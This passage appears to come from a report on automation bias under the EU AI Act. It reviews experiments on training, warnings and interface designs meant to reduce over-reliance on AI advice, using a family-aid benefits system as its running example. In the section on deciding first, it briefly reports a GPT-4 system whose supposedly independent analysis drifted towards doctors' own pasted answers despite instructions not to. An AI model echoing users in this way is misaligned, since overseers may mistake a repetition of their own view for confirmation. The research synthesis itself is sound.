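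The course would then cover automation bias itself. For illustration, the trainer could use the case of the unemployed mother, starting by giving everyone the documents but showing only half of the group the wrong proposal. If that half chose lower amounts on average, the officials would see the effect on their own decisions. With a small group the difference could be due to chance, so the trainer should have results from earlier courses ready.

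The second half of the course would use AESIA's forced-error mode in a test environment. Each official would process 40 invented applications and receive feedback after each one. Six of the applications would contain a forced error. In four of these, the proposed range would be wrong in a way the documents reveal, as in AESIA's example. In the other two, the system would fail to label estimated income, so officials also practise looking for problems without a warning. Some of the 34 correct proposals should look surprising at first, so officials learn to accept good advice as well as reject bad advice.

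Six errors in 40 applications is 15%, about twice the 7% rate in the provider's test. At 7%, officials would see only about three errors, which is little practice for a half-day course. But the higher rate could make them too suspicious, so the trainer should tell them the real rate at the end.

The provider would supply the course material, the invented applications and the forced-error mode. The deployer would organise the course and give officials time to attend. AESIA's advice supports repeating the course after each new version of the system, while a shorter exercise every three months is only an example. The deployer could contribute new practice cases from successful appeals, since the EDPS recommends collecting feedback from the people affected by decisions. These cases are especially useful for training because both the system and an official may have been wrong. But families rarely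 appeal when they receive too much money, so the deployer would also have to recheck a sample of approved applications to find overpayments.

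## Does being told about automation bias reduce it?

The instructions, reminders and course for the family-aid system are based on the assumption that officials who know about automation bias will follow fewer wrong proposals. Experiments only partly support this. In the most direct test, training about the bias reduced commission errors by about a third but did not change omission errors. Short warnings that an AI system can make mistakes have had less effect, often none that researchers could measure.

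Much of this research also tests the effect of telling people that the software makes mistakes, whereas Article 14(4)(b) concerns their own tendency to follow it. A recruiter can believe that her ranking software is fallible and still feel sure that she would notice its mistakes. Skitka's work with flight simulations is the main exception to this focus on the software.

### Training about the bias itself

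Skitka used the same flight simulation as in her comparison of students with and without an automated aid, but this time all 144 students had the aid. A third flew alone and the rest flew in pairs, with one student at the controls while the other helped watch the gauges and worked through multiplication problems. Over four simulated flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. As before, the students knew that only the aid could be wrong, but the experimenters gave them one of three versions of the training.

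| What the students heard about checking | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and the map | 3.84 (64%) |
| They must check every instruction | 3.31 (55%) |
| They must check every instruction, because people over-rely on such aids and make omission and commission errors, which they can prevent | 2.59 (43%) |

The students who learned about the bias followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than those who had the usual training. This is the best evidence for the awareness duty, because the training described the same tendency as Article 14(4)(b).

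However, these students were also ordered to check every instruction, so the fairest comparison is with the students who got that order but no explanation of the bias. The two groups differed by only 0.72 errors. Skitka reports this difference as statistically significant, but her averages and standard deviations, with 32 solo students or pairs in each group, put it at about one and a half times its standard error, and researchers usually look for about twice. Her own analysis also took the other conditions into account, which can make a comparison more precise. The difference between the bias training and the usual training is three times its standard error. The bias training as a whole therefore very probably worked, but it is less certain that explaining the bias added anything to the order to check.

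None of the measures tested significantly reduced omission errors. The students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%), and the training made no significant difference, even though the bias training had told them to watch the gauges when the aid was silent. Adding a second crew member did not significantly reduce either type of error. Neither did showing half the participants the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. That prompt resembles a permanent banner in the ranking software.

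Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the experiment with Rosenblatt in 2000 and reported the same contrast between the two types of error. This may be because a wrong instruction on the screen can prompt a student who remembers the training to check the gauge. When the aid misses an event, no prompt appears, so the student has to keep checking gauges that are nearly always normal while also following a moving target.

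Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell (2001) ran a parallel study with professional pilots. Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem in these crews too. All the pilots flew in pairs, so the study could not show whether a second pilot helped, but it does show that professional experience and a second pilot are not enough to remove the bias.

Two later reviews seem to disagree about training. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that automation bias affects both experts and novices and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Goddard and colleagues, who reviewed clinical decision support two years later, emphasised information, training and responsibility as successful remedies, according to *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023). Skitka's experiment is compatible with both conclusions, because the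 students who learned about the bias made fewer commission errors but still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

### Hearing about failures or seeing them

A trainer can describe a system's failures to people or let them experience the failures. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared the two methods in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008). In their experiment, 23 engineering students operated a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check everything themselves by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and a graph of recent readings.

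All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half of them, the aid worked perfectly throughout training. For the others, it missed two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter told them which faults they had noticed. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last.

When the aid missed a fault for the first time in the test, 80% of the students who had only heard about failures missed it too (about eight of ten), compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail (about two of eleven). With groups this small, the exact size of the gap is unreliable. Those who had seen failures also looked up more information while the aid was silent, about 19 items a minute compared with 14.

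By the second missed fault, the gap had almost closed, at 22% and 18%. The other students had apparently learned from one failure during the test what the warning had not taught them. This is encouraging for a provider because people learn quickly from a failure, but it is also worrying because, in a benefits office, the failure an official learns from may leave a family without money for rent.

The experience did not help the students catch wrong advice. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of them ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from the same laboratory that found the opposite pattern. Students who had seen false diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard about failures, but they did not watch the system more closely when the aid reported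 no fault. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail, so Bahner and colleagues argue that training has to include failures of each main function. This supports including cases where the system fails to warn among AESIA's forced errors.

The experiment shows that adding experience to the warning helped considerably, at least with omission errors. Because every student received the warning, the experiment does not show whether the warning itself helped.

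### Warnings attached to AI advice

Kupfer and colleagues compared a warning with no warning in a task close to the applicant-ranking example. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with up to ten minutes per job. A dashboard rated the applicants, and the participants believed it was an AI system. For each job, it overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title.

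One group of participants read only how the dashboard worked. Another also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information before deciding. The warning increased some kinds of checking. In the first round, the warned participants opened an average of 15 pages of detail about the applicants, compared with 8 in the other group. In the second round, they spent 32 seconds reading transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds in the other group.

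The warning did not lead to better choices. Warned participants picked an average of 4.39 suitable applicants out of five in both rounds, while the others picked 4.10 and then 4.46, with no significant difference in either round. The warned participants' extra checking may have been in the wrong place, since the dashboard's errors could be discovered on the pages about each applicant's background but not in the transcripts. The task was also easy, with averages above four out of five in every group, which left little room for improvement. The sample was too small to detect a modest effect.

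Participants who opened more of the background pages selected more suitable applicants, whichever instructions they had read. So a warning that directed participants to those pages might have worked better than a general request to check all relevant information.

The warned participants also rated their own decisions higher, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72. Two of the four questions behind that score were about how thoroughly they had checked, and they had some reason to rate themselves higher on those, so the difference does not necessarily show that the warning made them overconfident.

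A much shorter warning did not measurably change how often medical students took advice attributed to ChatGPT. In the randomised trial *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak and colleagues gave 186 fourth-year students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After the students answered, they read feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other diagnosis. Half of them also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

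The trial is good evidence that a one-line warning like this does not make people less deferential. It is weaker evidence about over-reliance, because the researchers deliberately made the cases ambiguous, so a student who switched to the other diagnosis was not necessarily wrong to do so. The cases also gave students little to check, whereas a radiologist who reads the same warning can go back to the image.

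Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, compare 18 studies of how people use AI advice, mostly from chatbots and search tools. They find that general warnings, though easy to add, have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures tested. In one of the studies, by Spearing and colleagues, countermeasures such as a general disclaimer made people more sceptical of AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false statements.

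More specific information seems to work better. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which people read short descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. The descriptions improved error detection and led to more appropriate reliance in three types of task. This supports the separate error rates in the family-aid instructions, because officials can use them to see where to look for errors, whereas a statement that the system can make mistakes applies equally to every file. The evidence is limited, and it comes mainly from people doing short tasks of their own rather than from overseers working through other people's cases.

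### Do doctors with AI training resist wrong advice?

Many employers will offer general AI courses rather than training on automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT as well as ordinary medical resources.

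The researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to receive unmodified suggestions and the other half to receive suggestions with serious errors inserted into three of the six. Doctors given unmodified suggestions named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors given some wrong ones. After adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points. A broader score, which also covered the doctors' evidence and next steps, was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second.

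These averages understate the effect on the cases with errors, which made up only half of the total. If the two groups did equally well on the other half, the unadjusted gap on the cases with errors was about 29 points. The averages also include participants who never looked at the suggestions. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

As in the 2023 mammography experiment, no group worked without AI, so some of the gap is loss of help rather than harm from bad advice. More importantly for the awareness duty, every doctor had taken the course, so the trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune, but it does not show whether the training helped. Untrained doctors might have done just as badly, or much worse. A provider therefore could not cite the trial as proof that training is useless. A certificate from such a course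 would also not prove that a deployer's staff would notice errors.

Medical educators are also trying courses that combine teaching with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits and then worked with a chatbot in a diagnostic exercise. Bahner's results suggest that the exercise could matter more than the lecture, as long as the chatbot makes the kinds of mistakes students need to learn to catch.

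### Accountability as a contrast

An employer can also hold people accountable for their decisions, which gives them a motive to check the system's output rather than information about their own bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in another flight simulation in 2000. Kupfer and colleagues report that participants showed less automation bias if the experimenters had made them responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

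Other attempts have been less successful. Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) made pilots accountable during simulated flights in modern cockpits, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. However, the researchers noticed this only when they looked back through the results, and it may simply reflect that careful pilots feel accountable.

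The remaining participants in the personnel-selection experiment read that the GDPR made them responsible for the decision, that they had to check the dashboard's assessment and that they would have to explain their choices afterwards. They reported feeling more responsible, but they didn't check more or choose better than the group with basic instructions. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that accountability may work when people have to answer for how they decided, but not when they have to answer for the result. They add that people in any experiment already expect to be evaluated, which makes the effect of extra responsibility hard to measure.

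AESIA's advice on point (b) relies heavily on overseers knowing that the final decision is theirs. The personnel-selection experiment suggests that a sentence saying so in the manual will do little to reduce automation bias. A deployer may reduce it more by regularly discussing decisions with its officials, but this is an extrapolation from flight simulations, and the provider cannot hold those discussions for the deployer.

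### Why knowing may not be enough

According to Blanchard and colleagues, a warning has to make the overseer doubt the output, then check it, and then act on what she finds. The experiments show failures at each step. Kıyak's warning may not have created any doubt. Spearing's participants became more sceptical but remained just as susceptible to particular false statements. Kupfer's participants checked more, though partly in the wrong place. In Bahner's experiment, a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had looked up all the information they needed to recognise that the diagnosis was false.

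Skitka did not settle whether people who make commission errors overlook contrary evidence or discount it. Evidently both happen. Students who followed the false diagnosis had earlier checked, on average, about half of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for those who rejected it, so failing to look was the more common problem.

People cannot easily control their attention just by knowing about automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with monitoring for their attention. An official who processes one family's application while on the phone with another may understand automation bias well, but she still cannot give both tasks her full attention.

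People may also accept that the bias exists without applying it to themselves. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) found that people considered themselves less prone to a range of biases than the average American. They did not study automation bias, so applying the result here is an inference. If it does apply, a sentence such as "people tend to over-rely on AI" can lead readers to think of their colleagues instead of themselves. The sample text for the family-aid instructions adds "and you may too", which helps only a little, if at all. Officials would find the bias harder to dismiss if they were shown how a wrong proposal shifted their own group's decisions, as in the example course.

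Repeating a warning may also make it less effective. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of AI disclaimers, raises the possibility that people stop noticing a warning they see constantly, or that they take it as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. Both effects are plausible, but neither is well established for AI advice. The failure of the "Verify" prompt in Skitka's experiment is consistent with the first, although the prompt might have been ineffective from the start.

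Finally, checking takes time, and knowing about the bias does not make it quicker. Suppose a full check of each family-aid proposal takes three minutes and 7% of proposals are wrong. Checking 100 proposals takes five hours and finds at most seven errors, or one every 43 minutes. If the provider improves the system until only 1% of proposals are wrong, each error takes five hours to find. An official with a queue of applicants has a strong reason to skip the check, since the proposal will nearly always be correct. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify.

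These explanations call for different remedies. Training could address the belief that only other people are biased, but it could do little about a workload that leaves no time for checking. The deployer controls most of that workload.

### No effect, a brief effect or general distrust

A warning about automation bias may change nothing, wear off after a few days, or make people reject more of everything, so that they catch more errors but also reject good advice. These failures can look alike if researchers count only how many wrong outputs people accept.

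Of these outcomes, "no effect" has the best evidence, but only for short, general warnings. Even for these, a statistically non-significant result does not prove that the effect is zero, especially in a small experiment with an easy task, like the one on personnel selection.

The experiments by Skitka, Bahner and Kupfer don't show how long a benefit lasts, because the students all received their instructions in the same session as the test. This is a serious gap in the evidence for a clause that requires overseers to "remain" aware. The one-third reduction in commission errors after bias training may have lasted, or it may have disappeared by the following week.

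The bias training in Skitka's experiment may have made participants distrust the aid in general. Her report gives each group's errors on the six wrong instructions and the six missed events, but not how often each group followed correct instructions. Compared with the usual training, the bias training prevented an average of 1.25 commission errors (following a wrong instruction) per participant or pair. In her earlier experiment, the aid gave 88 correct instructions and six wrong ones. With that mix, students whose distrust led them to reject just two of the correct instructions would have added more errors than the training prevented.

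The personnel-selection experiment shows no sign of such a loss. If the warning had made participants reject the dashboard's advice indiscriminately, they would probably have chosen fewer suitable applicants, and they did not. To distinguish better judgement from blanket caution, a study must measure responses to correct and wrong outputs separately. The experiments so far neither confirm nor rule out the systematic overcorrection that Laux and Ruschemeier warn about.

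### From the laboratory to daily work

Awareness measures may work less well in an office than in an experiment. Experiment participants have just read the warning and know that someone is watching. They also see errors often, which keeps the warning credible. The aid failed on three of the 14 faults in Bahner's test, and ChatGPT's suggestions were wrong in half of the cases that one group of Pakistani doctors received. An overseer whose system is right for weeks gets daily evidence that the warning was exaggerated, and Bahner and colleagues cite several studies in which very reliable systems led to complacency.

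But most of the participants were students with nothing at stake, and a recruiter or doctor may take a warning more seriously because a mistake would hurt someone. Kupfer and colleagues expect that experienced recruiters would trust their own judgement more and rely less on the system. They also think instructions could have a stronger effect under a real workload, where there is more automation bias to reduce. However, a heavy workload also leaves less time to follow the instructions.

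Evidence from real workplaces is scarce and hard to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which doctors saw patients with or without a chatbot's help in preparing the consultation. The researchers looked for signs that the doctors were adopting the chatbot's assessments. A statistical model could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly.

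The researchers regard this as compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. It is weaker evidence against automation bias. If the chatbot usually reached the same conclusion the doctor would have reached alone, a doctor could defer to it every time and the average note would look almost the same. Over-reliance would show only in the cases where the chatbot was wrong, and the comparison did not examine those separately.

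For a provider preparing for December 2027, the experiments support training that explains the bias, requires checks and lets overseers experience both wrong advice and missing warnings, much more strongly than they support a general disclaimer. But the evidence for this training comes from small studies of students lasting a few hours, so a provider that relies on it should test its own overseers again after several months of ordinary work.

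## Do changes to the interface and workflow work better than awareness?

There is only weak evidence that changes to the interface or workflow work better than training. One might expect them to, because they affect every case, while training only helps if overseers remember it when they need it. Several designs make people less likely to follow wrong advice, but they often seem to make people reject more correct advice as well. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared two designs with a written disclaimer on two tasks. The disclaimer did best on one task, and none of the three was clearly best on the other.

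### Thinking before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing designs make users think before they can see or accept the system's advice. The idea is that people who already have an answer in mind will compare it with the advice instead of adopting the advice.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the questions it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates. One forcing design made participants choose before seeing the suggestion, then let them revise their choice. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button. In the comparison designs, participants saw the suggestion and an explanation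 immediately.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants who saw its advice immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% under the forcing designs. On the same questions, participants found the right ingredient 49% of the time with no AI, 27% with forcing, and 8% when they saw the advice immediately. Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so these results give no evidence that deciding first works better than a 30-second delay.

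Participants found the right ingredient on 57% of all questions with forcing and 56% without it. Since the AI's suggestions were right on three quarters of the questions, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on those questions from about 72% to 67%. This estimate is rough because it comes from rounded figures, but a loss of that size would cancel most of the gain on the questions where the AI was wrong.

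Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). Participants who trusted a system more, or were keener to use it again, tended to do worse when it was wrong. A provider that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction may therefore choose one that encourages over-reliance.

Newer experiments with language models only partly confirm these results. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review plans and drafts that an AI had produced for five writing tasks. Three of the tasks contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

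The experiment by Ghosh and colleagues does not show that any of the questions worked better than none. The researchers conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively, and the group that answered them did over-rely least. But that group differed significantly only from the group that considered changes to a key step, not from the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the control group. Participants rated the combination of both exercises the most helpful, although it did not measurably improve their judgement.

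Deciding before seeing the AI's opinion can also reduce the benefit of good advice. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors up to six diagnostic cases each and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss them. Some doctors could see the AI's opinion from the start, while others recorded their own assessment first. The first group scored 85% and the second 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the first group did significantly better, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient.

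The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it, so the trial mainly measured how well doctors used good advice. It is a useful warning for a provider whose system is more accurate than its overseers, but it gives little evidence of how those overseers would handle a wrong diagnosis. Deciding first added 57 seconds on average to cases that took about ten and a half minutes, though this difference could also be due to chance.

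Everett and colleagues also noticed that when doctors decided first and had to paste their answers into the system, the AI's supposedly independent analysis seemed to drift towards those answers, despite instructions to the contrary. An overseer could then mistake a repetition of her own view for confirmation. In the family-aid system, the provider should keep the official's first assessment from the model until the model has produced its proposal.

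### Explanations and sources

Explanations can make a wrong answer look well founded, even though they should help people notice when a system has reasoned badly. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations on three sets of tasks in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, right or wrong, and did not increase the benefit of working with it.

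*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result with chatbot answers. The researchers gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw the chatbot's answers, some of which were wrong, with or without an explanation and links to sources.

| What participants saw | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
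|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Participants agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong on their own. Explanations increased agreement with both correct and wrong answers, so they reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance. When there was no explanation, sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten points without reducing agreement with correct ones. With sources, participants spent about 30 seconds longer on each wrong answer and 11 seconds longer on each correct one. They opened a source only about a quarter of the time.

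Participants were more accurate, however, when they saw an explanation that contradicted itself, as three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half. Such a contradiction makes an error easy to spot because the reader does not have to look anything up.

These results fit a theory from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) that people weigh the effort and benefit of checking an AI against those of simply relying on it. The paper reports five studies with 731 people, most of which used a maze-solving task with a simulated AI. Over-reliance depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake. If the theory is right, an explanation reduces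 over-reliance when checking it takes much less effort than solving the problem again. A label showing that the system has estimated a family's income since April meets that condition, but three paragraphs on how the system weighs income probably do not.

The effort needed to correct an error also affects whether people correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions attributed to an AI system if correcting them took extra work. A provider can reduce this effort, for example by letting an official change an amount on the same screen where she would accept it. This is one of the few measures that doesn't obviously take users more time or make them less satisfied, although very easy corrections might also lead to more careless ones.

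Radiologists seem to benefit from some explanations but not others. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each. One group worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's advice as a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group that worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than the short-answer group.

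Step-by-step reasoning seems to cause less over-reliance than a list of five diagnoses, but no less than a short answer. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning gave the same diagnosis in 30% of cases, compared with 25–31% for those shown the short answer and 63–80% for those shown the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses may discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth.

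Even that comparison is uncertain, because the AI made different mistakes in each format. It was wrong on four patients with step-by-step reasoning, five with the short answer and seven with the list, counting only the first diagnosis on each list. Step-by-step reasoning still did best after the researchers adjusted for the AI's correctness, but it had no significant advantage when they kept only the patients for whom the AI was equally right or wrong in every format. They attribute this to losing the cases where support mattered most. The step-by-step answers were also about three times as long as the short ones.

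Sources can mislead professionals as well. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported the AI's answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 correct ones.

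In 48 cases, the physician started with the correct answer and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. They had already decided for themselves and examined the evidence, which is more than many interfaces would require, but they still gave up a correct answer in about a third of the 48 cases.

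Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign how convincing the sources were. Harder questions may have produced both more convincing sources and less confident physicians, so the sources may explain only part of the difference. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also reports mixed results from earlier experiments. Access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations that offer weak support can also increase trust. A provider that adds sources should therefore check whether they support the output, and link to the relevant passage so that the overseer can check too.

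### Showing how certain the system is

A confidence display is meant to direct an overseer's limited attention to the cases that need it most. This works only if the system is less accurate when it reports less confidence. Language models often don't meet this condition if the display relies on their own wording. According to research cited in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), models are less accurate in English when they use expressions of certainty. A provider would have to calculate confidence another way and check it against real errors.

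Even a reasonable display of uncertainty may not change much. In the meal experiment, one comparison group saw a percentage whenever the AI was uncertain, but its results did not differ significantly from those of the group that saw only the explanation. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a field study of gig drivers who used a tool that estimated earnings, found that the effect on trust and reliance depended on how the tool showed uncertainty.

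The most encouraging result with professionals comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). In this trial, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

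Both groups had AI training, so the trial shows that a design measure can help people who are already trained. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9 points. It also combines cases with and without errors, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from rejecting wrong advice.

Part of the traffic light's benefit may also have come from giving the doctors better information, the combined judgement of three more AI systems, rather than from helping them make better use of the same information. If all the models make the same mistake, the light will be green for a wrong recommendation, and an overseer who has learned to trust it will have even less reason to check. The provider would also have to pay for three extra assessments of every output.

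### Inserting known errors into live work

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require Threat Image Projection, the airport practice of inserting fictional threats into screeners' X-ray images. Airports use it because real bombs and weapons are so rare, and to identify screeners who miss too many threats.

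The technique keeps people searching for something they almost never find, so it is a plausible remedy for omission errors in particular. But baggage screeners mainly look for weapons rather than judge an AI system's advice, and the experiments with AI advice described here planted errors in research tasks rather than in ongoing work. Any benefit for overseers of AI systems is therefore an extrapolation, though a reasonable one given how quickly Bahner's students learned from a failure they had seen.

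Inserted errors are most useful when real ones are rare. In the family-aid example, an official handles 30 applications a day at 12 minutes each. If 1% of the system's proposals are wrong, she sees a wrong one about every three days. Adding one invented application a day with a wrong proposal would give her more than one error a day to find. It would take her 12 minutes, or about 3% of the time she spends on applications. If 7% of the proposals are wrong, she already sees about two errors a day, and an invented one adds much less. The exercise would still be useful because she would be told when she missed the invented error, whereas nobody tells her about the real errors she misses.

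Even in aviation, Riz à Porta and colleagues note, some projected images look unrealistic, which could make the technique less effective. Officials would learn to recognise invented families if the families' income histories were implausible. Too many planted errors could also make officials suspicious of correct proposals, so the deployer should track how often they reject correct ones.

### Comparing a disclaimer with design changes

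Most of these experiments compare one design with another or with no measure, so they can be compared only indirectly with the research on warnings. Bo and colleagues made a direct comparison. They recruited 400 people online and gave them two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test. Participants answered each question alone, then saw advice written by GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made the advice wrong half of the time.

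One group saw the advice unaltered. For another, the advice ended with a reminder to verify the information, because the AI might not have the full context. A third saw the advice with highlighting on words the model had low confidence in. A fourth saw an argument that never stated the answer it supported, so they had to work it out. The table covers only cases in which the advice differed from the participant's first answer. The last column is calculated from the results, assuming that people would react the same way if the advice were right in 90 of 100 such disagreements.

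| Type of advice | Followed wrong advice | Rejected correct advice | Wrong choices per 100 disagreements, if 90 pieces of advice are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 56% | 34% | 36 |
| Advice with a disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 31 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | 47 |
| Answer not stated | 37% | 42% | 42 |

Both designs reduced over-reliance more than the disclaimer did, but only the disclaimer significantly improved people's ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice. People also rejected correct advice more often under both designs, though these increases could be due to chance. If the increases are real, both designs would do more harm than good with a fairly accurate system.

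Participants who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as the control group, while those who used either of the two designs spent significantly longer. All three groups found the advice less helpful than the control group did, and the highlighting also made people think the advice was less accurate.

In the other task, participants looked at photographs of a jar and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans it held. None of the measures significantly improved people's ability to distinguish good advice from bad. Advice that explained the calculation but left out the final number had the largest effect. If any move towards the advice counts as following it, participants followed bad advice 57% of the time instead of 85%, but they also ignored helpful advice 33% of the time instead of 9%. They spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their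 own estimate.

The disclaimer's success on the logic questions is surprising because Kıyak's medical students ignored a similar warning. Participants in both experiments answered alone first, so this step cannot explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that anyone can check an argument about a logic question by rereading the question, whereas the medical cases were deliberately ambiguous. This would fit Vasconcelos's theory, since a reminder to check is only useful if checking is possible and fairly easy.

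The disclaimer's placement may also have helped. It appeared at the end of every piece of advice, just before participants answered again, and *The Transparency Trap* summarises research showing that placement affects whether people notice a warning. But the result rests on two logic questions and a session of about ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues doubt that a fixed disclaimer would keep working in long-term use. The disclaimer also differed somewhat from the awareness that Article 14(4)(b) describes, because it reminded people that the AI might lack information, not that they tend to over-rely on it.

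In Skitka's flight simulation, bias training significantly reduced commission errors, by about a third, but adding a second crew member did not. Cognitive forcing, a design change, reduced over-reliance by a quarter in the meal experiment. The tasks were too different for a ranking, but these figures give no reason to assume that a new interface works better than good training.

### When is the extra caution worthwhile?

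On the logic questions, leaving out the answer reduced over-reliance by 19 percentage points and increased under-reliance by 8. If every error is equally bad, a design that makes people this much more cautious reduces the total number of errors only when the system is wrong in more than about 30% of the cases where the overseer disagrees with it. At that rate, the system is wrong in 30 of every 100 disagreements and right in 70, so the design prevents between five and six errors and causes about as many.

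The threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If following wrong advice does three times as much harm as rejecting correct advice, the design is worthwhile once about 12% of the advice is wrong. A provider could therefore justify a demanding design for refusals of family aid but not for small adjustments to the amount. The percentages come from a logic test and would be different in a benefits office, so the provider would have to measure them by testing its own overseers.

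A provider can also use slow measures selectively. In the family-aid example, 25% of proposals are wrong when months are missing from the income record, compared with 4% in the largest group of applications. Requiring a first assessment only for applications with incomplete income records, and for a random sample of the others, would take much less time than requiring one for every application. Officials could still compare their own views with the system's where errors are most common, and a proposal that a competent official disagrees with is usually more likely to be wrong.

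### Does a design count if nobody becomes more aware?

A 30-second delay can reduce over-reliance even if users are never told about automation bias. In the meal experiment, participants followed less of the AI's wrong advice under the forcing designs, but they did not report significantly less trust in it. Such a delay would count towards effective oversight under Article 14(1), but on a literal reading it would not by itself meet the awareness duty in Article 14(4)(b).

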